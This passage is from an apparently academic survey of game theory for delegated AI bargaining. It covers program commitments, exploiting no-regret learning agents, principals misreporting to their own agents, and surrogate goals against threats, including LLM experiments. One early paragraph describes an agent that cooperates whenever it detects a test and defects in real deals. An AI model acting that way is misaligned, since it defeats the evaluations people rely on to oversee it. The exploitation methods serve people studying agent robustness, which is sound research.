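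Schlegel and Sun point out that program commitments run into problems when others can't fully inspect the code. Attestation can prove which program is running, but this helps little if an LLM makes the program's important decisions. In the data swap, ordinary code could check that a file is complete and release it only in exchange for the other firm's file. If an LLM decides whether the data is good enough to send, the other firm has to predict what the LLM will decide.

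A rival could instead test the agent from outside, but an agent that can tell tests from real deals could cooperate in every test and defect when the data is valuable. Duclaux and colleagues prove that conditional commitments achieve nothing if both sides can always switch in this way to a program that looks the same to the other and acts differently. Without randomisation, the only outcomes left are those of the original game, which in the data swap means mutual defection.

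The other side only needs to know how the program will act in this deal, so the program does not have to be fully readable. A small, readable piece of code that controls the exchange can be enough, even if the other side cannot inspect the model that searched for the partner and negotiated the terms.

### What disclosure costs

A firm may have to reveal other facts about its agent in order to prove one. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. One has a strong army and could avoid the war by letting inspectors see it, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose the other country gains 10 by attacking the weak point and loses 15 by attacking the wrong place. It would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it does not attack. After an inspection, it could attack the weak point and gain 10. The strong country may therefore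 refuse the inspection even though this leads to war.

A buyer who publishes a prompt to prove that it will not pay more than 65 faces the same problem if the prompt also reveals that the item is worth 100. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that conditional commitments may be impractical because they require revealing strategies or source code.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making the disclosure conditional too. The strong country's program reveals its information only if the other side's program is committed to settling peacefully and not using the information to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for games with private information, which shows that conditional disclosure lets players reach any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if punished. They describe this result as an upper limit on what agents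 could achieve, since current systems lack the necessary abilities.

The commitment also has to cover everyone who sees the information. If the seller's program is committed to ignoring the figure of 100 but a salesperson can read it in the log, the seller can ask for 99 next time.

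## Rules for agents that learn during play

If an agent never changes, a rival can keep trying tactics against it until one works, as the profit-seeking rival did in Wang and colleagues' study. A principal can respond by letting the agent learn from its results and drop whatever loses money. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) notes that sellers on marketplaces such as Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms to choose their actions, and that many marketplaces offer such algorithms to their users.

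A learning rule is a commitment because it fixes in advance how the agent will respond to every sequence of results. A rival who knows the rule can steer the agent by arranging its results, and a marketplace that supplied the algorithm knows the rule. Steering takes many rounds, so it is a danger in advertising auctions and daily pricing, but hardly one in the sale of a house.

### Regret and swap regret

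Suppose an agent chooses among a fixed set of actions, such as ten prices, in each of T rounds. Let aₜ be the action it takes in round t, and rₜ(a) what action a would have earned in that round. Regret compares the agent's result with that of the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = maxₐ Σₜ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)]

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the rival does. A standard example is exponential weights, which chooses each action with a probability that rises with the total the action would have earned so far. With ten prices and 10,000 rounds, Hartline's bound on its average regret is about 3% of the highest possible payoff. Such algorithms have to randomise, because a rival that could predict the next action could make that action worthless every time.

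Swap regret compares the agent's result with that of the best rule π for replacing each action by another:

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)]

Swap regret covers rules such as "charge 80 whenever you charged 70, and leave the other prices alone". Ordinary regret covers only the rules that replace every action with the same one. An agent with low swap regret therefore also has low regret, but the reverse is not always true.

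### Free items first, high prices later

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this difference. In its example, rescaled here, a seller offers one item per round. The item is worth 25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 in a quarter and 100 in a quarter, for an average of 50. Only the buyer knows the value in each round. A seller who has to post the same price in every round earns at most 25 per round on average.

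Now suppose the buyer's agent uses a mean-based algorithm, one that almost never picks an action whose total payoff so far is clearly below the best. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The agent learns separately for each of the three values. The seller lets it bid either 0, which wins nothing, or 100, which wins the item at a price the seller chooses. That price is 0 for the first 300 of the 600 rounds and 100 for the rest.

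- When the item is worth 100, the agent always bids 100, since it never loses by doing so.
- When the item is worth 50, the agent gains 50 in each free round and loses 50 in each expensive one. Its total for bidding 100 stays positive until the end, so it keeps buying.
- When the item is worth 25, the agent gains 25 in each free round and then loses 75 in each expensive one. The total reaches zero around round 400, and the agent stops buying.

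The seller makes about 100 sales in rounds 301 to 400 and another 100 in the last 200 rounds. It earns 20,000, or 33 per round instead of 25. Braverman and colleagues proved that with more bids and more careful timing, a seller can get almost 50 per round, nearly the whole surplus. The seller doesn't need to know how likely each value is.

Three features of the agent make this possible. First, its totals count old rounds as much as new ones, so early gains hide current losses. Second, it compares its results only with fixed bids for the same value. When the item is worth 50, it never evaluates bidding as it does when the item is worth 25, which would mean stopping at round 400. Third, it can bid more than the item is worth.

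A hard cap on bids removes only the last of these. Suppose the agent never bids above the item's value and pays whatever it bids. The seller can accept bids of 50 throughout but accept bids of 25 only after the first third of the rounds. When the item is worth 100, the agent keeps bidding 50 to the end, because that bid earned a profit while 25 was winning nothing, and its total profit stays higher until the end. The seller earns about 29 per round. Braverman and colleagues derive a formula which implies that no seller could get more from a no-regret agent that never overbids.

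They also designed an algorithm that removes the second feature. An agent that uses it has no regret for not having acted as if the item were worth less to it. In the long run, the seller can do no better against this agent than to post the best fixed price, which earns 25.

Braverman and colleagues cite a study that found that advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing placed bids largely consistent with no-regret learning. The study makes the assumption of no-regret learning plausible, but it doesn't show which algorithms the advertisers used or whether anyone exploited them.

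### Two hundred rounds of a small game

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis from auctions to games in general. They use a game like the following, with the rival's payoff first:

| | Agent plays Left | Agent plays Mid | Agent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Rival plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

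The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the rival could earn by committing to fixed odds and letting the agent respond. Here it is zero. If the rival plays Bottom more than half the time, the agent's best response is Mid, and the rival loses 2. If the rival plays Bottom less often, the agent responds with Right or Left, and the rival averages at most zero.

A rival that changes its play over time can do much better. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far, and the rival plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100. The totals are what each action would have earned by the end of each 100-round stretch.

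| Rounds | Rival | Agent | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Rival earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 10 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101–110 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −90 | 0 | 0 |
| 111–200 | Bottom | Right | −90 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

During the first 100 rounds, Mid's total payoff falls so far behind that catching up takes the whole second half. While it catches up, the agent plays Right and the rival earns 2 per round. The rival's average over all 200 rounds is 0.9. A real mean-based algorithm would shift more gradually, but Deng and colleagues proved that the same plan works against any such algorithm if the game is long enough.

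The agent earns 0 in total, and no single action played in every round would have earned more, so its regret is zero. But in each of the last 90 rounds it would have earned 1 by playing Mid instead of Right, so its swap regret is 90.

### Why low swap regret caps the rival

Blum and Mansour's 2007 method turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. The agent runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns mainly from rounds in which the agent was likely to play that copy's action. Each copy recommends a probability for every action. The agent then chooses its own probabilities x so that x = xQ, where each row of Q is one copy's recommendation.

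In the game above, the copy for Right has learned very little by round 111. As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret agent that switches to Right starts collecting fresh evidence, which immediately favours Mid because the rival is playing Bottom. The agent soon moves to Mid, and the rival loses 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues proved that no plan can beat such an agent in the long run. The proof groups the rounds by the agent's action. In the rounds where the agent played Right, the rival played some mixture of Top and Bottom. If Right was not a best response to that mixture, the agent would have gained by replacing it, and its swap regret would be high. With low swap regret, each action is therefore close to a best response to what the rival did in the same rounds. The rival's average in each group then cannot be much above the Stackelberg value V. In Hartline's version, the rival's overall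 average is at most

V + C × r,

where r is the agent's average swap regret per round and C is a constant that depends on the game.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an algorithm can end up with a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which a rival earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over the same rounds. In that game, the rival's payoff is half of what the agent would have gained by swapping actions. Low swap regret is therefore necessary, as well as sufficient, to keep rivals from earning much more than the Stackelberg value in every game of this kind. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough when the agent has only two actions, or when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

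Deng and colleagues also showed that, under mild conditions, the rival can get close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret agent by playing its best fixed odds in every round. A principal can do the same when its counterpart learns. Suppose a buyer that never pays more than 65 meets the same seller's learning agent every day. The seller's agent finds that asking for 80 earns nothing and asking for 65 earns 5, so it learns to ask for 65. The buyer doesn't have to publish or prove its limit, but it misses some deals while the seller's agent is learning.

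### Private information

The buyer in the auction of Braverman and colleagues had only two bids, 0 and 100, yet the seller earned 33 instead of 25. This is consistent with the result for two actions, which assumes the agent has no private information. A buyer with three possible values is in effect choosing among eight plans, each with a bid for every value.

With only two bids, the agent had low swap regret for each value. The seller could still exploit it, so running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value is not enough. Mansour and colleagues make this point in general and propose a stronger measure, polytope swap regret, which is based on replacing whole plans. An agent's behaviour can often correspond to more than one mixture of plans, and the measure uses the mixture with the lowest regret. They prove that if an agent keeps this regret low, a rival can't get more than the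 Stackelberg value in the long run, even when the agent has private information.

The protection can take a lot of computation because the algorithm's running time depends on the number of possible plans. With ten prices, there are 1,000 plans if there are three possible values and ten billion if there are ten. According to Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found efficient algorithms in 2025 for a related measure, profile swap regret, and proved that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to prevent this kind of manipulation.

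Mansour and colleagues left open whether low polytope swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (2024) showed that it is necessary for algorithms that learn only from rewards, as long as none of the agent's possible types is negligibly rare.

### Misinforming one's own agent

A principal usually has to report private information, such as its costs or how much it values an item, to its learning agent, which uses these figures to earn as much as it can. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) showed that the principal can often do better by misreporting them, because they also influence what the other side's agent learns.

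One of their examples is the quantity game from the discussion of strategic delegation, in different units. If firms A and B both report their costs truthfully, no-regret agents settle at an average of 4 units each, and each firm earns 16.

If A tells its agent that each unit costs 3 less than it really does, the false report has the same effect as the visible bonus of 3 per unit and raises A's true profit to 18. B never has to see the report, because B's agent learns from market prices what it would otherwise have to read in A's instructions.

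Each firm earns only 11.52 if both misreport, so firms that keep their agents' instructions secret can end up in the same costly race as firms that publish them.

The effect of misreporting depends on the game. In games like matching pennies, where the two sides want opposite outcomes, a user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest. If both misreport as well as they can, they earn the same as if both had been honest.

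In a companion paper on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that the usual advice reverses when people bid through common learning agents. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people who bid for themselves do best to bid their true value, but users of learning agents can gain by misreporting their value to the agents. In a first-price auction, where people normally bid below their value, users do best to tell their agents their true value.

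### Limits of the guarantee

The cap on exploitation holds only in the long run. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound on total swap regret over T rounds with N actions grows like √(T N log N). Ignoring constant factors, an agent with ten prices needs about 9,000 rounds to bring its average swap regret down to 0.05, and an agent with a hundred prices needs about 184,000. An agent that bids for advertisements may play that many rounds, but one that renews a supply contract every month won't. *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) describes newer algorithms that need far fewer rounds when there are many actions, but the number of rounds grows exponentially as the target for average regret shrinks. Unless the set of actions has some structure, the number of rounds an algorithm needs must grow quickly either with the number of actions or as the target shrinks.

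A small remaining regret can let the rival earn much more than its Stackelberg value. Hartline gives a game in which the rival earns 1 if it plays Up and the agent plays Left. The agent earns a small amount, such as 0.01, if the rival plays Up and the agent plays Right. All other payoffs are zero. The rival's Stackelberg value is zero because the agent's best response to any chance of Up is Right. Yet an agent with an average swap regret of only 0.005 may let the rival earn 0.5 per round. The agent loses very little, so this matters mainly to a principal who competes with the rival.

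The cap also doesn't ensure a fair split, since the Stackelberg value can be almost the entire surplus. Suppose the sale between 60 and 100 takes place every day and the seller always asks for 99. A no-swap-regret buyer's agent learns to buy, because buying earns 1 and refusing earns nothing. The seller keeps 39 of the 40, which the cap allows. A buyer that could commit to a limit of 65 against a learning seller would keep 35.

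Learning can thus be a disadvantage. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) points out that a player facing a no-swap-regret agent can secure its Stackelberg value by not using no-swap-regret learning. In the quantity game, two learning agents earn 16 each, but if A always makes 6 units while B keeps learning, A earns 18. A pair of no-swap-regret agents is stable only if both already earn close to their Stackelberg values, which is often impossible.

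The theory also assumes that the same game repeats with a known list of actions, and that after each round the agent can work out what its other actions would have earned. In Hartline's basic model, an action affects only the current round's payoff. That model does not cover a negotiator whose harsh offer today loses a customer for good, or one whose possible actions include every sentence it could write.

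### Several learning agents at once

Low swap regret was enough against one rival, but a marketplace owner may face many sellers' agents. Collina and colleagues give an example with two agents that each have low swap regret. In each round, the owner and both agents each pick 0 or 1. Each agent wants to match the owner, and the owner wants the two agents to differ.

If the owner sticks to fixed odds, even 50:50, the agents tend to drift towards the same number because both react to the same chance runs. If the owner alternates strictly between 0 and 1, both agents stay close to 50:50 and differ about half the time, which is better for the owner. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about a hundred-thousandth of the owner's highest payoff per round. The true advantage may be larger, and it does not disappear with time.

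Collina and colleagues also designed algorithms that prevent this manipulation while keeping each agent's swap regret low. In every round, the agents compute a Nash equilibrium among themselves, which is a set of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own. This can take an impractical amount of computation in large games, and they proved that no method is fast in all games unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The agents must also know each other's payoffs, which competing sellers rarely do. If one agent abandons the plan, the others can detect a drop in their own earnings and switch to Blum and Mansour's method. For repeated auctions of a single item, Collina and colleagues cite efficient methods from 2024 and 2026.

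### Whether LLM agents learn safely

An LLM agent that keeps notes on earlier deals also learns, but nobody has written down its update rule. Its principal therefore has no bound on the agent's regret, while a rival may still discover by experiment how the agent reacts.

Training may be able to supply such a rule. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proves that a very small network trained to minimise swap regret can reproduce Blum and Mansour's algorithm. The network is built from the same kind of component as an LLM but has only one layer, so the proof is weak evidence about a full-sized model that also has to read a rival's messages.

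*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that LLM agents can reach a Nash equilibrium without special training if they infer the other side's strategy from past rounds and plan ahead, and if the game repeats indefinitely. The experiments used a small reasoning model, Qwen 3.5-27B, in five repeated games against copies of itself. Unlike the rival in the game of Top and Bottom, a copy doesn't set out to mislead the agent for a hundred rounds and then profit from what the agent has learned.

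A principal who needs a guarantee today can let a no-swap-regret program choose from a fixed list of prices and use the LLM only to write messages. As long as the LLM can't change the prices, the guarantee covers them, but it doesn't cover what the LLM reveals in its messages.

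## Protection against threats

A program that picks prices from a fixed list can stop an agent from overpaying, but it doesn't help when a rival threatens to do damage unless its demand is met. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent agrees, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out the threat, Bob loses customers and Alice loses $100, so both are worse off than if she had made no threat.

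A threat is an announced action that harms the target and the threatener would not otherwise want to take. Alice's campaign is a threat if she has no other use for the advertisements. A seller who says he will sell to someone else unless he gets 80 is not making a threat if he would go to the other buyer anyway.

Once the target has refused a demand, carrying out the threat leaves the rival worse off in that deal, so the target has reason to suspect a bluff. The rival can remove that doubt with a reputation for following through or with a smart contract that carries out the threat automatically.

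### Three ways to respond

Suppose a rival demands 30 and threatens an action that would cost the principal 100 and the rival 10. This rival always carries out its threat if the agent refuses the demand, but the agent doesn't know that.

An agent that decides case by case will take some threats for bluffs. If it gives in 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.4 × 100 = 40 per threat from threats carried out and 0.6 × 30 = 18 from concessions. The rival gains an average of 18 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 per threat, so it has an incentive to make more threats.

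The agent could instead follow a rule of never giving in. If the rival knows about this rule and believes the agent will follow it, the rival can only lose 10 by making a threat, so it does better to make none. But if the rival makes a threat anyway, the principal suffers the full harm of 100.

The third policy is a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. Bob could tell his agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

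| Policy | Average concession | Average harm | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case by case | 18 | 40 | 14 |
| Never give in, and the rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never give in, but the rival threatens anyway | 0 | 100 | −10 |
| Surrogate goal, and the rival threatens it | 18 | 0 | 14 |

The choice between the policies depends on how many threats a refusal rule would prevent. If a fraction f of the threats are still made under the rule, the principal loses 100f for every threat it would otherwise have faced. The rule is better than deciding case by case, which leads to a loss of 58, if f is below 0.58, but it is better than a surrogate goal that attracts every threat only if f is below 0.18.

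A rival might ignore a refusal rule because it hasn't heard of the rule, doesn't believe it, has already bound itself to carry out the threat, or wants to make an example of the principal. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, argues that a refusal rule makes threateners worse off and so gives them a reason to punish anyone who adopts one, and the punishment would target what the principal really cares about. A surrogate goal that leaves the threatener's prospects unchanged doesn't create this incentive. Baumann suggests that an agent could adopt a surrogate goal first and consider refusal rules afterwards, so that any punishment would target the surrogate.

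His example of a surrogate goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. He says the method solves only part of the problem, because the agent still hands over resources when it gives in, and a successful extortionist may grow more powerful.

### Why no estimate of bargaining strength is needed

The 60% in the example is a guess, and a real principal would rarely know the figure, but the argument for the surrogate goal doesn't depend on it. If the agent gives in with probability p, the rival's average gain is 30p − 10(1 − p) under either kind of threat. The surrogate goal reduces the principal's average loss from 30p + 100(1 − p) to 30p, an improvement of 100(1 − p), which is never negative.

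The principal could instead pay the rival a fixed sum to go away. At p = 0.6, any sum between 14 and 58 would leave both sides better off, and at p = 0.3, the range is 2 to 79. To choose a sum, the two sides have to agree on how the dispute would otherwise have gone, and the rival has a reason to exaggerate its prospects.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalise the idea. They consider principals who leave a game Γ to their agents and cannot predict the outcome, which they call Π(Γ). The principals may instead tell their agents to play a changed game Γˢ, with fewer actions or different goals. The changed game is a safe Pareto improvement if

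uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) with certainty, for every principal i,

where uᵢ is what principal i truly cares about, whatever goal the agent has been given. "Pareto" refers to the condition that nobody ends up worse off.

In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or yield, and can arm or stay unarmed. If only one country arms, it invades the other, gaining 5 while the other loses 5. The table shows the remaining cases, with the first country's payoff first.

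| | Both armed | Both unarmed | Both unarmed, as the agents are told to value it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| First demands, second yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First yields, second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The argument has four steps.

1. Whatever the other side does, arming is better than staying unarmed, so by default both agents arm. They may then both demand the desert, which means war.
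2. The countries tell their agents to stay unarmed and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war.
3. The agents now face the same numbers as before. If they would both have demanded when armed, they both demand now.
4. In that case the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth what it was worth before.

Each country's instruction has to depend on the other giving the matching one, because otherwise a country could arm in secret and gain 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that programs that read each other's code can sustain such an arrangement as a program equilibrium, provided the default outcome gives each side at least the payoff it could secure if the other tried to minimize it.

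Now suppose each country sees a 90% chance that it would demand and the other would yield, and a 10% chance of war. Each then expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 in total, no fixed division can give both countries 1.5. Yet both will accept the changed game, because each expects 1.9 from it. They can agree to it without settling which of their contradictory beliefs is right.

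Sometimes one principal can do this alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource, which the second robot manages. The first robot does best by stealing, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. The robots also have to choose between two projects, and their owners disagree about which is better. If the first owner forbids its robot to steal and has it value the projects as it would under restricted access, the second robot can open up access. The owners still disagree just as much about the project, but each gets 1 more than before if both robots settle on the same one. Their payoffs rise from 2 and 4 to 3 and 5 for the first project, and from 4 and 2 to 5 and 3 for the second.

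### The assumptions

The argument needs no probabilities, but it does assume two things about the agents.

- **Dominated actions don't matter.** An agent never takes an action that is worse than some other action whatever the rival does, and removing such an action doesn't change how the agents play.
- **Equivalent games go the same way.** Once such actions are gone, if two games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs, the agents reach corresponding outcomes in both.

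The first assumption may fail if the agents can make further commitments of their own or play the game repeatedly. An armed agent that expects to meet the same rival next year may hold back for reasons the table doesn't include.

The second assumption ignores labels and context. Schelling observed that people often coordinate on whichever option stands out, even when the payoffs give no reason to prefer it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters should count as part of the game, and they leave such games aside. This is a serious restriction for language models, because they respond to text. A threat to burn money and a threat to spread rumours may have identical payoffs in the formal game, but an LLM may respond to them differently because they are worded differently.

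A safe Pareto improvement is also an improvement only on the default. In the first table, a refusal rule that the rival respects leaves the principal better off than a surrogate goal does. Showing that a plan makes everyone better off than the default doesn't show why a principal should choose it over every other plan. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, discusses this gap in the theory. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* covers the related case in which both programs make demands.

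### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether an LLM can treat a surrogate threat as it would treat a real one. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to buy an expensive listing in its business directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spend a certain sum spreading damaging rumours if he refuses. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same sum. A third version contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

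The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. A successful method would make the model give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the default threat, and change nothing else about the model. The researchers compared three main approaches.

1. **Prompting.** A long prompt explained surrogate goals and gave examples of how to recognise a surrogate threat.
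2. **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the most successful version, they took the model's own answers to default threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats.
3. **Three-step scaffolding.** A program called the model three times, each time with a fresh context. The first call decided whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the second call rewrote it as the corresponding default threat, so that ScamCo once again threatened to spread rumours. The third call answered the rewritten text.

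The separate contexts matter because they keep the fact that the threat was harmless from the model that makes the decision. If that model's context included the fact that ScamCo would only burn its own money, the model might have no reason to give in.

Fine-tuning reproduced the normal response best, and scaffolding did nearly as well. Prompting did much worse on every model. It also changed how the models responded to ordinary threats, while the other two methods barely affected those responses.

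Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Scaffolding changed the models' behaviour in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with a little over 5 for the prompt with step-by-step reasoning, about 9 for fine-tuning, and more than 10 for the prompt without such reasoning. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not lower GPT-4's scores.

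Scaffolding didn't work with every model. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that the researchers got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The ranking plausibly holds for newer models too, but the size of the differences may not. The models tested are several generations old, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. A current model might follow the long prompt far more exactly, and it might also be quicker to notice that burning money hurts nobody.

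The researchers partly created the normal behaviour that the methods had to reproduce. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote instructions to correct both tendencies, since otherwise they would have had nothing to test. A surrogate goal is of no use to a principal whose agent already refuses every threat, and giving in to pointless threats is a more urgent problem than the one a surrogate goal addresses.

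The scenarios were also fixed texts with no live rival, so the experiment shows that an agent can respond correctly to surrogate threats, but not that anyone would choose to make such threats.

### Whether the rival will change its target

If both threats work equally well and have the same downside for the rival, it has no reason to threaten the surrogate instead of the original target. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original target. If it gives in to those 58% of the time instead of 60%, the rival's average gain from them falls from 14 to 13.2, so the rival does better by threatening the surrogate. But a rival that overlooks the surrogate goal will carry out 42% of its threats instead of 40%.

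The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another way: making surrogate threats cheaper. The agent could treat the burning of 5 as seriously as a harmful action that costs the rival 10. A rival who trusts the agent then gains 16 per threat. This gives the rival a reason to switch but also makes threatening the principal more profitable.

Doubt about the agent's goal makes switching much less attractive. Suppose the rival believes with probability c that the agent really has the surrogate goal, and that otherwise the agent will ignore the threat. If burning costs the rival k, its average gain from a surrogate threat is

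c(18 − 0.4k) − (1 − c)k.

The rival's expected gain from the surrogate threat must be at least 14, its gain from an ordinary threat. If the surrogate threat costs k = 10 to carry out, the rival must be completely certain that the agent will respond to it as it would to an ordinary threat. With k = 5, the rival must be about 90% sure, and even with k = 0 it must be 78% sure. A slightly lower cost therefore can't make up for serious doubt about how the agent will respond.

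The rival has good reason to be doubtful, because once it has switched to burning money, the principal would like the agent to stop giving in, which would save 18 per threat at no risk. A principal who can edit the prompt unobserved can make that change at any time. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises a broader version of the problem, in which people who expect conflict to be harmless make higher demands from the start. Its agenda suggests that a surrogate goal may have to come before any other bargaining commitments, so that an agent with something at stake decides what to demand.

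Baumann argues that a rival's doubt does the principal little harm. If the rival doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it threatens the original target and the agent responds as it always did, so the result is no worse than without the goal. He adds that the best time to announce a surrogate goal is before adopting it, because an agent that already has one would rather keep it secret than attract threats. A developer can avoid this problem by building the goal in from the start. Remote attestation could help prove that the goal is present, especially for the three-step method, in which ordinary code controls the sequence of calls.

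Another response is to leave the agent's goals unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that proving what an agent wants takes a lot of insight into how it makes decisions. They propose promises that others can check afterwards from what each side did. The two sides first agree what each combination of otherwise meaningless tokens will oblige them to do. They then play a game with those tokens, for instance by each writing "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and revealing the slips at the same time.

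*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments between the players. In one of its examples, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so by default the second player never concedes.

| | Without tokens | With tokens |
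|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first slip reads "dare" and the second "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays it 3. If both read "dare", a lottery makes both players swerve with probability 7/12 and dare otherwise, for an average payoff of −2. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the players face the same strategic problem with better results. A court or a deposit could enforce the agreement, because anyone can see whether the second player conceded and the first one paid. But both sides have to agree to it, whereas a principal can adopt a surrogate goal without the rival's consent.

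### When the original target is worth more to the rival

Even a rival that fully believes in the surrogate goal may threaten the original target as well, to make its threat as large as possible. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal without an upper limit. A rival that wants to make a larger threat can then threaten to build a bigger platinum sphere, or to burn more money, instead of also threatening the principal's business.

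The rival may also know things about its own costs that the principal doesn't. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who privately knows what each threat would cost it, for example in damage to its reputation. Suppose the negative advertisements would also bring the rival some customers, so their true cost is 2 instead of 10. Threatening to run them yields 18 − 0.4 × 2 = 17.2 on average, compared with 14 for threatening to burn 10. The rival keeps threatening the advertisements, and the principal can't tell why the surrogate goal has failed.

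The mismatch can also make a surrogate threat safer for the rival than the original, and the principal might then face more threats than before. For example, spreading false rumours may be illegal, while burning one's own money usually carries less legal risk. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate whose drawbacks for the rival rise and fall with those of the original threat. He concedes that this is difficult, since circumstances change and differ from one threatener to the next.

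Several principals can also undermine each other's surrogate goals. Suppose a rival can pressure ten firms at once by threatening to block a port they all use. If each firm's agent has a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals pressures only one firm, so the rival gains more by threatening the port. A shared surrogate goal would solve this, but it would also expose each firm to threats meant for the others.

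### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might pursue that goal even when nobody is making a threat. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues imagine one that spends its principal's resources campaigning against art installations that burn banknotes. Baumann suggests either choosing a surrogate that almost never occurs naturally, like his platinum sphere, or keeping the goal dormant until someone makes a threat. Three-step scaffolding takes the second approach by passing text without a surrogate threat to the model unchanged, which probably explains its small side effects.

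An agent with a dormant goal needs a way to detect threats, but whether a demand is a threat depends on what the rival would otherwise have done, which the agent usually can't observe. Suppose a supplier says it will stop deliveries unless the price rises by 10%. The demand is ordinary bargaining if the supplier loses money at the old price and would stop anyway, but a threat if deliveries are profitable and it would stop only to apply pressure. The supplier may send the same message in both cases. Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

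A refusal rule is especially sensitive to such mistakes. In the sale between 60 and 100, suppose a seller truthfully says that she will go to another buyer unless she gets 85. A buyer's agent that mistakes this for a threat and refuses gives up a gain of 15. If the agent instead treats threats as bargaining, rivals can get around the rule by describing their threats as business decisions.

Surrogate goals make the task easier, because the agent only has to recognise one kind of announcement, an offer to burn one's own money, which honest suppliers rarely make. The agent can handle everything else as it did before, including threats that it fails to recognise. In the experiment, some models read "burning money" as a figure of speech for wasting it and gave in to pointless threats, until the researchers changed the prompt to say that the burning was literal.

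Choosing the right response is harder when the agent can do more than accept or refuse. Bob's agent could answer negative advertisements with a positive campaign, but no campaign offsets the burning of $100. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues leave open what an equivalent response to the burning would be. They suggest instead judging such an agent by how much other agents can extract from it with each kind of threat.

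## When both sides commit
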